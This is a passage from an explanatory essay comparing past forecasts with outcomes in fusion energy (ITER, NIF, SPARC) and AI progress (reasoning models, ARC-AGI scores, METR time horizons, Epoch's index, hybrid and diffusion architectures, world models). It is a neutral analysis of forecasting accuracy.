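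A presentation on that baseline by Becoulet, of the ITER Organization, lists the reasons as late deliveries, quality problems, difficulties with the regulator, the pandemic and "unrealistic plans". Nuclear Engineering International reports that the managers also replaced the planned beryllium wall with tungsten and gave up the 2025 first plasma because it would have meant running a machine with known defects. Most of these problems come from building something enormous for the first time with parts from many countries. More money in the 1980s might have let engineers build the intermediate machines and make such mistakes on a smaller scale.

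### The ignition shot of 2022

On December 5, 2022, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California ran the first fusion experiment to release more energy than went into its fuel chamber. It fired about 2 megajoules of laser light at a capsule and got about 3 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 1.5. By April 2025, NIF had reached a gain of 4.13, and eight of its shots had produced gains above 1. Its timetable had called for ignition by 2012, so the forecast was ten years too early.

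At NIF, "ignition" has a weaker meaning than in a tokamak. NIF's operators use a definition from the US National Academies, which only requires the fusion energy to exceed the laser energy. A shot in August 2021 had already started a burn that spread through the fuel, with a gain below 1. The triple product also stops being useful at about that point. Wurzel and Hsu note that it falls in the best NIF shots, because a stronger burn blows the capsule apart sooner. A forecaster still plotting it would have recorded those shots as a decline.

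The result settled an important question of physics, but a power plant remained a long way off. NIF's laser draws roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so even the record shot released fusion heat equal to only about 3% of that electricity. Newer lasers waste much less. But if one turned 10% of its electricity into light, and the plant turned 40% of the fusion heat into electricity, the capsule would still need a gain of 25 just to power the laser, about six times the record. A plant would also have to fire several times a second, all day, with cheap capsules, whereas NIF had managed eight successful shots in two and a half years.

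### Stronger magnets

The other change since the 1990s is in the magnets tokamaks can use. ITER's magnets use superconductors, which carry current without resistance, but the materials available when engineers designed ITER stop superconducting in very strong magnetic fields. Newer "high-temperature" superconductors, which manufacturers can now make as long tapes, work at much higher fields. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is using them in a compact tokamak called SPARC. The company's article *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026) traces SPARC's design to Alcator C-Mod, an MIT tokamak whose final run, in 2016, broke a record.

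The benefit of a strong field follows from two relations. At reactor temperatures the fusion power in each cubic meter rises roughly as the square of the plasma's pressure. The pressure a tokamak can hold is some fraction, *β*, of the magnetic pressure, which rises as the square of the field *B*. Combining them gives

fusion power density ∝ *β*² × *B*⁴

The magnetic field at the center of the plasma is 5.3 tesla in ITER and 12.2 tesla in SPARC, so SPARC's field is 2.3 times as strong. At equal *β*, fusion power per cubic meter is proportional to the fourth power of the field, so SPARC would produce about 28 times as much.

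But the designs don't have equal *β*. Wurzel and Hsu list a central temperature of 20 keV for both, with SPARC's plasma four times as dense. At the same temperature, power density rises as the square of density, so SPARC's would be about 16 times ITER's. SPARC should still reach a triple product of about 6 × 10²¹, close to ITER's 7 × 10²¹, in a plasma with roughly a fortieth of the volume.

A smaller machine is cheaper and quicker to build, which addresses the problem that stalled the trend. However, the force on the magnets grows as the square of the field, and a compact power plant has to pass a great deal of heat and many neutrons through a small wall. ERDA's planners already had high-field tokamaks among their options in 1976, but they lacked a superconductor that could produce the field without using huge amounts of electricity. Research outside fusion led to the discovery of high-temperature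 superconductors in 1986, ten years too late for their plan.

### The latest dates and who doubts them

ITER is now scheduled to start research in 2034, fuse deuterium alone in 2035, and fuse deuterium with tritium in 2039. Crews lowered the seventh of the reactor core's nine sections into place in November 2026, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) puts assembly about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule. The last two sections are due in the first half of 2027, and crews must then weld all nine together.

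The private companies promise more and sooner. In 2021 Commonwealth expected SPARC to run in 2025, but by 2024 it had moved the date to 2027. Writing for the company in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) expects SPARC to be the second machine, after NIF, to produce net fusion energy. The company has said its first power plant, ARC, will supply electricity in Virginia in the early 2030s. It raised another $1 billion in July 2026, and three of its funding rounds since 2021 total about $3.7 billion, based on figures in World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Another American company, Helion, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028.

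Several informed observers expect fusion timelines to slip. *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), published by Fusion for Energy, the agency that manages Europe's share of ITER, says that many of the dates in the 2030s and early 2040s are developers' targets that nobody independent has validated. It adds that no device yet combines high performance with the long running times, repeatability and equipment that a power plant needs. The energy writer Yurman notes that none of the 53 American fusion companies has produced sustained net energy. In October 2025, Europe's auditors warned that the cost of Europe's share of ITER alone had grown by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, and they questioned whether the European Union could finance it (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power*).

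The companies' dates deserve somewhat more weight than Bhabha's because they depend on physics that tokamaks have already demonstrated and on money already secured, though the same was true of ITER in 2010. Governments have become more careful. The European Commission's strategy of December 2026 promises rules and financing for commercial fusion plants by 2034 but gives no target date for electricity.

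### A different market

Early forecasters assumed that cheap fuel would make fusion attractive, but most of the cost of fusion electricity will come from building the plant. TIME reported in 1955 that a pound of heavy hydrogen cost $140, compared with $11,000 for a pound of pure uranium-235. In 1976, ERDA's list of fusion's advantages began with an inexhaustible fuel supply at essentially zero cost. Fuel prices are a poor guide to how well fusion will compete, as they were when gas lamps competed with electric ones.

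Sunlight is also free, and the equipment for using it became cheap while fusion researchers were waiting for their next machine. Adjusted for inflation, solar modules cost around $100 a watt in 1976 and about 1/400 of that in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar electricity to be even cheaper by 2050, the 2012 European roadmap's target year for fusion electricity. Wind power and batteries have also become much cheaper.

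A fusion plant would therefore earn little on a sunny afternoon. Its best customers would be those who need steady power at night and in winter, and it would compete for them with batteries, gas and ordinary nuclear plants. Some buyers are willing to pay for steady power. In 2025, Google agreed to buy half of ARC's planned output for data centers that run around the clock.

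## When AI moved from pretraining alone to reasoning models

Reports that gains from pretraining were slowing appeared in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. The target dates of many forecasts made around then have already passed.

### Two earlier changes of method

Until about 2012, most image-recognition programs relied on features that engineers had designed by hand, such as rules for finding edges and corners. A deep neural network, which has many layers of adjustable values, learns its own features from examples. In 2012 a deep network from the University of Toronto entered ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photographs. The network's five guesses missed the right label for 15% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

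A year earlier Andrej Karpathy, then a computer vision student, had tried a similar test, sorting 400 tiny photographs by hand. He got 94% right, while the best programs got about 80%. He thought it would be hard to improve the programs much further, and that they might reach 85% to 90%. Deep networks passed 90% in 2013.

The next change was from recurrent networks to transformers, another kind of deep network. Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward, so a computer can't easily split the work into parallel parts. During training, a transformer processes all the words of a passage at once, which suits graphics chips. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave a median forecast of 2026 for when a program would write a high-school essay good enough for a high grade. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and chatbots built on transformers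 could write such essays by early 2023.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares other forecasts from that survey with what happened. A program that did not use a transformer won at poker in 2019, as the researchers expected. Programs could explain their moves in a computer game in 2022, four years earlier than the researchers expected.

### The slowdown reports

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic too. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that "there is no wall".

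The evidence was thin because most of it came from unnamed employees describing models that outsiders could not test. It was also consistent with the scaling trend continuing unchanged. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had estimated that a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. By that rule, ten times the compute cuts the error by only 11%, and the next 11% cut takes another factor of ten. A company could therefore be disappointed by what it got for its money even if the trend held.

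The forecast that text would run out had more evidence behind it. In June 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that people had published the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable text. Meta had trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, a twentieth of that. If training sets doubled every year, developers would use up the stock in a little over four years. Epoch's median estimate was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. In an earlier version, from 2022, Epoch had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026.

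François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a stronger claim based on a set of puzzles he designed in 2019 to test whether a program can solve problems unlike those it has seen. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) concluded from models' scores on the puzzles that progress towards general intelligence had stalled between 2020 and early 2024. In their view, models had memorized more and more without becoming more general.

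A few people had allowed for both a slowdown and a way around it. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 essay, predicted that developers would stop adding parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and that scaling might "finally disappoint" within two years. It expected more from "inner monologue", in which a model writes out its thoughts before answering, and suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden jump. Its author has since marked as the most important error a different prediction, that big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months after the essay appeared.

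### How a model learns to reason

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so a model that answers a hard problem immediately can use very little. Writing out intermediate steps lets it use more computation and build on its earlier results. Researchers had known since 2022 that asking a model to write these steps helps, and reasoning models are also trained to do so.

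The developer starts with a pretrained model and many problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the program checks only the result. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, training adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in those two more likely. After many rounds, the model learns to try several approaches and correct its own mistakes. The developer needs problems and a checker but hardly any new human text, so the limit that Epoch had estimated does not restrict this method.

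Compute now also matters when the model answers. It can write for longer, or make many attempts and give the most common answer.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the clearest account of these gains in January 2025. It took one pretrained model and trained it further using only reinforcement learning. On a difficult American high-school mathematics exam, the model's score rose from about 16% to 71%, and to 87% when it made many attempts and took a majority vote. None of the improvement came from more pretraining.

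Reasoning models did not replace pretraining the way transistors replaced tubes, because developers still pretrain them first. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts pretraining among four drivers of progress that have all kept working. The other three are reinforcement learning, compute used at answer time, and the software that lets models act as agents.

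### The 56-year forecast

Chollet's puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, show how badly a trend line could fail. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of colored grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. A straight line through those two points rises 1.25 points a year and reaches 75% in 2080. A preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% in December 2024.

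The two starting figures are real but come from different sets of puzzles. Chollet and Knoop's report gives GPT-3's 0% on the public set and GPT-4o's 5% on a "semi-private" set that only outside companies' models had seen. GPT-4o scored 9% on the public set. The report also gives the best score by any kind of program, and most of these programs did not use a large language model. The table extends each version of this function-level record in a straight line.

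| Record | 2020 | 2024 | Years to reach 75% | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models, different puzzle sets | 0% | 5% | 56 | 2080 |
| GPT models, public puzzles | 0% | 9% | 29 | 2053 |
| Best program of any kind, early 2024 | 20% | 33% | 13 | 2037 |
| Best program of any kind, November 2024 | 20% | 55.5% | 2 | 2027 |

Tracking the function would have cut the error from 56 years to 13. The last row shows a change that came before o3. In the 2024 contest, programs adapted to each puzzle while they worked on it, for instance by briefly retraining themselves on its examples. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had GPT-4o write thousands of small programs for each puzzle and kept those that fitted the examples. This method scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o alone. Compute at answer time was therefore already producing large gains from an existing model.

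Chollet and colleagues correctly forecast in December 2024 that every leading AI system would adopt such search techniques, or similar ones, within 12 to 24 months. All the leading developers adopted reasoning models in about half that time.

The 76% score needs two qualifications. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training. ARC Prize, which runs the test, also found that the o3 released to customers in April 2025 was a different model, which scored 41% or 53% depending on how long it was allowed to reason.

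The preview was also expensive. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate that it cost $200 per puzzle for the 76% score and $20,000 for a second run that scored 88%. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, the cheaper run made six attempts at each puzzle and the other made 1,024. The second run used about 170 times as many tokens as the first.

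*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) argues that such scores aren't comparable with earlier ones because earlier contestants had far less compute. After allowing for the compute budget, it puts the score at 53%, which it calls "impressive but not revolutionary". It also points out that the 2020 contestants between them solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute-force search.

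Even if we exclude the preview, the 2080 forecast was off by about 55 years. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified that GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available model, scored about 90% at around $12 a puzzle.

The same thing happened with the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, which combines several rules in one puzzle. In May 2025 o3 scored 3% on it, and the best entry in that year's contest reached 24%. In January 2026 *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described AI reasoning as "fundamentally constrained by knowledge coverage", and the survey that year described the drop in scores between the two versions as a sign of fundamental limits. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

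### Time horizons

One set of puzzles is a narrow record. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, produces a broader one. It pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and security tasks and records how long they take, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent it fits a logistic curve that links the chance of success to the human time *t*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

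The time horizon *h* is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. An agent succeeds on 80% of tasks of length *t* when (*t*/*h*)^*k* equals 1/4. If *k* is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone.

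In its original March 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024. Poleg, who charts METR's later results, gives a doubling time of about 188 days over all years (3.8-fold growth a year) and 129 days since 2023 (7-fold growth a year).

This record lets us test how well the trend before reasoning models would have predicted what came after. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had one of about nine minutes. That is a doubling every 7.8 months, close to METR's estimate. The table extends this trend past the arrival of reasoning models. The horizons for models up to 2025 come from METR's first version of the test.

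| Model | Date | Forecast horizon | Measured horizon | Measured ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 17 minutes | 39 minutes | 2.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 24 minutes | about 1.5 hours | 4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 34 minutes | 2.3 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 45 minutes | about 5 hours | 7 |
| Best models | November 2026 | 2.2 hours | about a work week | 19 |

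The last row is only a rough comparison because it uses a newer and longer set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published that update for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the week-long tasks and for a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

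A forecaster who used the old trend therefore predicted the direction correctly but underestimated the slope. Over the first fifteen months, the forecast was too low by a factor of four. That error is far smaller than the 56-year line's, but larger than the error Farmer's group typically found after ten years in forecasts of a product's cost.

METR's measure has three main weaknesses. The first is that it runs out of hard tasks. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks only partly solve this, because METR has to time people doing them, and few people have time for a month-long task.

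The human completion times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic assumptions about this uncertainty. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

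Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how human time converts into difficulty for an AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed that range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration in that period probably came from the uneven unit. The growth since then did not, because it took place where the conversion is close to linear.

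### Epoch's index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. With *a* = 0.1, ten more index points raise a score from 10% to 23%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. The same progress looks small at either end of the scale and large in the middle. Because each model needs scores on only some of the benchmarks, Epoch can compare models from different years even if they have no benchmark in common.

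In December 2025 Epoch reported that the best score on the index had risen by about 8 points a year until 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It said the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, but its best estimate for the turning point was April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released. METR also found an early gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached a horizon of about 18 minutes in June 2024, twice GPT-4o's. Either developers were already using some of the new training methods, or part of the acceleration had another cause.

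The index may have accelerated a second time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of this to AI doing AI research. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, not from more research effort.

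One weakness of the index is that its points have no meaning outside it, unlike METR's hours. Another is that it can only average the tests that exist, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index in late 2026.

### A break, a faster trend or a different measure

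ARC-AGI-1 scores broke from their earlier trend, rising slowly for years and then jumping within months. METR's and Epoch's records look more like a bend, with steady growth before 2024 and steady growth about twice as fast afterwards. Part of the difference comes from the scoring scale. Pretrained models scored close to zero on the ARC puzzles for years, and a score near zero hides any progress until a model can solve a fair number of them.

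Part of the bend comes from a change in what was measured, through both the stretched minutes that Fithian found and spending. Scores before 2024 measured the model alone, but Chollet and Knoop pointed out that once a system can search for longer, its score also depends on its compute budget. The gain in the best results from 2023 to 2025 therefore reflects both better models and more spending. But the cost fell quickly, from hundreds of dollars a puzzle to about $12, so extra spending alone does not explain most of the gain.

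A more serious measurement problem is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and benchmarks are easiest to build from the same kind of task. The new method therefore produced the largest gains on the tasks that forecasters were tracking. Forecasts of transistors and DNA sequencers did not have this problem, because a calculation or a genome was worth the same whichever machine produced it.

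### How the forecasts scored

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

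| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic yearly revenue, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

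FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. Todd made his forecasts in August 2025, when reasoning models had been on sale for almost a year, and he was more bullish than most. He did not expect a score of 97% on FrontierMath until 2030.

He gives two reasons for his errors. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, which is roughly what Epoch's formula implies for low scores. And in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Over 20 months, a seven-month doubling time gives a 7-fold gain and a four-month one gives 32-fold. Halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale is 15-fold, about half of the faster trend's gain.

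The forecasts missed by the most in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The researchers had answered the survey three months after o1-preview came out, so seeing the new method was not enough to make them change their dates.

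Other forecasters did much better. Epoch AI found that the median forecast in a survey about the end of 2025 was 40% for FrontierMath, against an actual 40.7%. The median was also close on a test of AI research tasks, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey was prepared and 24% after OpenAI announced o3's result, so forecasters who had seen that result could start from the new level. Todd's forecast for a year later was lower than theirs. When Todd made that forecast, Epoch had already tested the released version of o3 at only about 10%, so a forecaster could reasonably have thought that the jump to 24% in December was exaggerated.

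Todd's review is not a neutral sample either, because he chose the questions and graded his own answers. He scored only five formal forecasts, three of which fell inside his stated range. Like most forecasters, Todd was right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. One of the more accurate forecasts was *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had considered extreme. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described.

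### Work that a program can't check

Progress looks slower on tasks with no checkable answer. METR's November update included some such tasks for the first time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

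Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The largest gap appears in figures from inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents at OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time with the length that Epoch's index and METR's trend predict for the same models. The predictions were 33 times the actual length for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The predicted length for the best model from any company on September 1, 2026, was 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure, which implies a figure of about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

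The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation through two measures, well beyond the 16 hours at which METR had stopped trusting its own results. The in-house tasks also differ from METR's, because researchers often give an agent less background than a colleague would have, and some of the tasks may be impossible. METR had already warned that its tasks are much cleaner than real work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

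Even so, a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss. A forecaster who took a week-long horizon to mean that an agent could do a researcher's work for a week would have been badly wrong. Agents are also improving at the messy tasks, but from a lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

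## What could replace transformers or pretraining, and how soon

Reasoning models sped up AI progress without replacing either the transformer or pretraining. A later change might replace one of them, and the effect on forecasts would depend on which. A new architecture would change how a network processes its input, but developers could keep training it on the same text with the same chips. A new way of learning would change what the network learns from, or let it keep learning after release, so developers might need new data and new measures of progress. For example, a robot that learns from the results of its own movements has no text-prediction score, so forecasters couldn't place it on the curve that links pretraining compute to prediction error.

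### New architectures

In a transformer, each token can draw on every earlier token through attention. The number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so a text 100 times as long needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons. A state-space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so 100 times the text takes 100 times the work. Unlike older recurrent networks, state-space models update the summary by a rule that graphics chips can compute in parallel during training. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023.

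A state-space model keeps a summary of fixed size, so it has to leave things out. A transformer can look up a phone number exactly as it appeared 50 pages earlier, but a state-space model can repeat the number only if its summary still contains it. Hybrid models therefore use mostly state-space layers and keep a few attention layers for looking things up.

In 2024 NVIDIA researchers trained a transformer, a hybrid and a pure Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion parameters. The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. The pure Mamba-2 model did worse when it had to copy details from its input. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) reexamined the same models, comparing the transformer's and hybrid's prediction errors on each token. The transformer did relatively better on passages that repeated earlier text, as one would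 expect if attention is better at looking things up. The paper concludes that the results "do not support a general claim that more recurrence improves performance."

Of these candidates, only hybrids are already used in large, general-purpose language models that anyone can download. NVIDIA released its Nemotron-H family in 2025, and *HydraHead* (2026), a study of mixing several kinds of attention, cites the 2026 hybrids Nemotron 3 Super and Olmo Hybrid. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, from October 2025, have nine Mamba layers for every attention layer, and IBM reported that they need over 70% less memory for long inputs and many simultaneous users. Researchers have also begun to study how hybrids find information in their input, as in *The Key Handoff* (2026). The companies with the strongest models publish few details of their architectures, so outsiders can't tell how far they have moved toward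 hybrids.

In January 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax released a model with 456 billion parameters that replaced full attention in most layers with a method that needs less computation. Its M2 model, released that October, returned to full attention. MiniMax's engineers explained that the methods that need less computation looked fine on ordinary benchmarks but showed weaknesses in larger models on multi-step reasoning.

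Diffusion language models change the order in which a model writes, but most still use a transformer, and developers still pretrain them on text. An ordinary model writes one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks, fills in many of them at once and revises the result over multiple rounds. If it writes 1,000 tokens in 50 rounds, it runs the network 50 times instead of 1,000, although each run takes more computation.

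The main measured benefit of diffusion models is speed. In 2025 the American company Inception Labs reported that its Mercury Coder Mini generated 1,109 tokens a second on a single NVIDIA chip, several times as fast as ordinary models built for speed. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion reached about 1,480 the same year. It roughly matched one of Google's small ordinary models on programming tests but scored 40% on hard science questions, compared with 57% for the ordinary model. Companies sell diffusion models mainly for uses where speed matters most, such as completing code while a programmer types.

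### New ways of learning

Later training stages, often reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have started to match and overtake pretraining in the computing power they use, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers. If pretraining were fully replaced, models would learn mainly from experience, without first being trained on text.

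World models are the best-funded attempt. A world model predicts how a situation will change, especially after an action, so a robot can compare the predicted results of several movements before making one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs, which builds such models. AMI reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). According to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, AMI uses LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA network turns video frames into compact descriptions and predicts the next description instead of every pixel of the next frame, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

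The clearest published result comes from V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings in 65% to 80% of attempts. In October 2026, Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI, told a Seoul conference about a study with a 70% success rate (김, 2026, *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*). He proposed combining world models with a faster kind of model that chooses movements directly. Such success rates are useful in a laboratory but too low for most factories. V-JEPA 2 also uses transformers, so LeCun's approach would replace language modeling but keep the transformer architecture.

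Continual learning, meaning learning that goes on after deployment, addresses a different weakness. Developers freeze a language model's parameters before release, so the model can use notes and earlier messages only while they are in its input. Simply continuing to train it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a model write study notes on a passage and train on them. Its score on questions about the passage, answered without seeing the text, rose from about 33% to 47%. As the updates accumulated, it did worse on earlier passages.

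A narrow version of continual learning is already in commercial use. Cursor, which makes programming software, reported in September 2025 that it updated its code-completion model several times a day, using data on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. It handled over 400 million requests a day, but it had one small task and got immediate feedback. Few of the jobs people want general-purpose models to learn are that small or give feedback that quickly.

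### The case that today's methods will not suffice

LeCun has argued for years that language models are useful but cannot lead to human-level intelligence. In November 2026 he repeated that a system trained only on text will never reach it (Sina, 2026). He expects the next breakthrough to come "not from ever-larger language models" but from systems that understand and act in the physical world, according to *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026).

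His best-known argument compares how much data a child and a language model take in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. A large language model's training text, 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, comes to roughly the same amount and would take a person many thousands of years to read. The child learns how objects behave from four years of watching, while the model needs nearly all the text people have published.

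Bytes are a poor measure of what a person or a model learns. Most of what the eye sends to the brain barely changes from one moment to the next, and people born blind grow up with normal intelligence. The leading models also learn from images and from reinforcement learning, so a limit on text alone may not apply to them.

In January 2022 LeCun made a claim specific enough to check. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a vastly more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models could answer questions about this. His position in October 2026 allowed for more. He said that AI mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software, according to inews24 (2026). He also expects AI to advance gradually, field by field, with no sudden leap to a superhuman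 system.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the missing piece is explicit reasoning with symbols, which he would combine with neural networks. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), written before ChatGPT, he answered the title's question with "Probably so." In May 2022 he also listed five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029, including working as a competent cook in any kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and translating any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. He said he would concede if AI managed three of them. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many already in computer-checkable form, so at least his forecast about proofs will probably turn out wrong, though his forecast about the cook looks much safer.

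Another objection, from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, is that a system trained mainly to imitate people cannot later become one that keeps learning by itself. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten debated this in 2026. One replied that reinforcement learning already changes a model's parameters through practice, and that developers freeze them for practical reasons. Another answered that practice before release does not produce a model that learns on the job. Neither side had an experiment to settle the question, and Byrnes wrote only that he "happen[s] to believe" the conversion is impossible.

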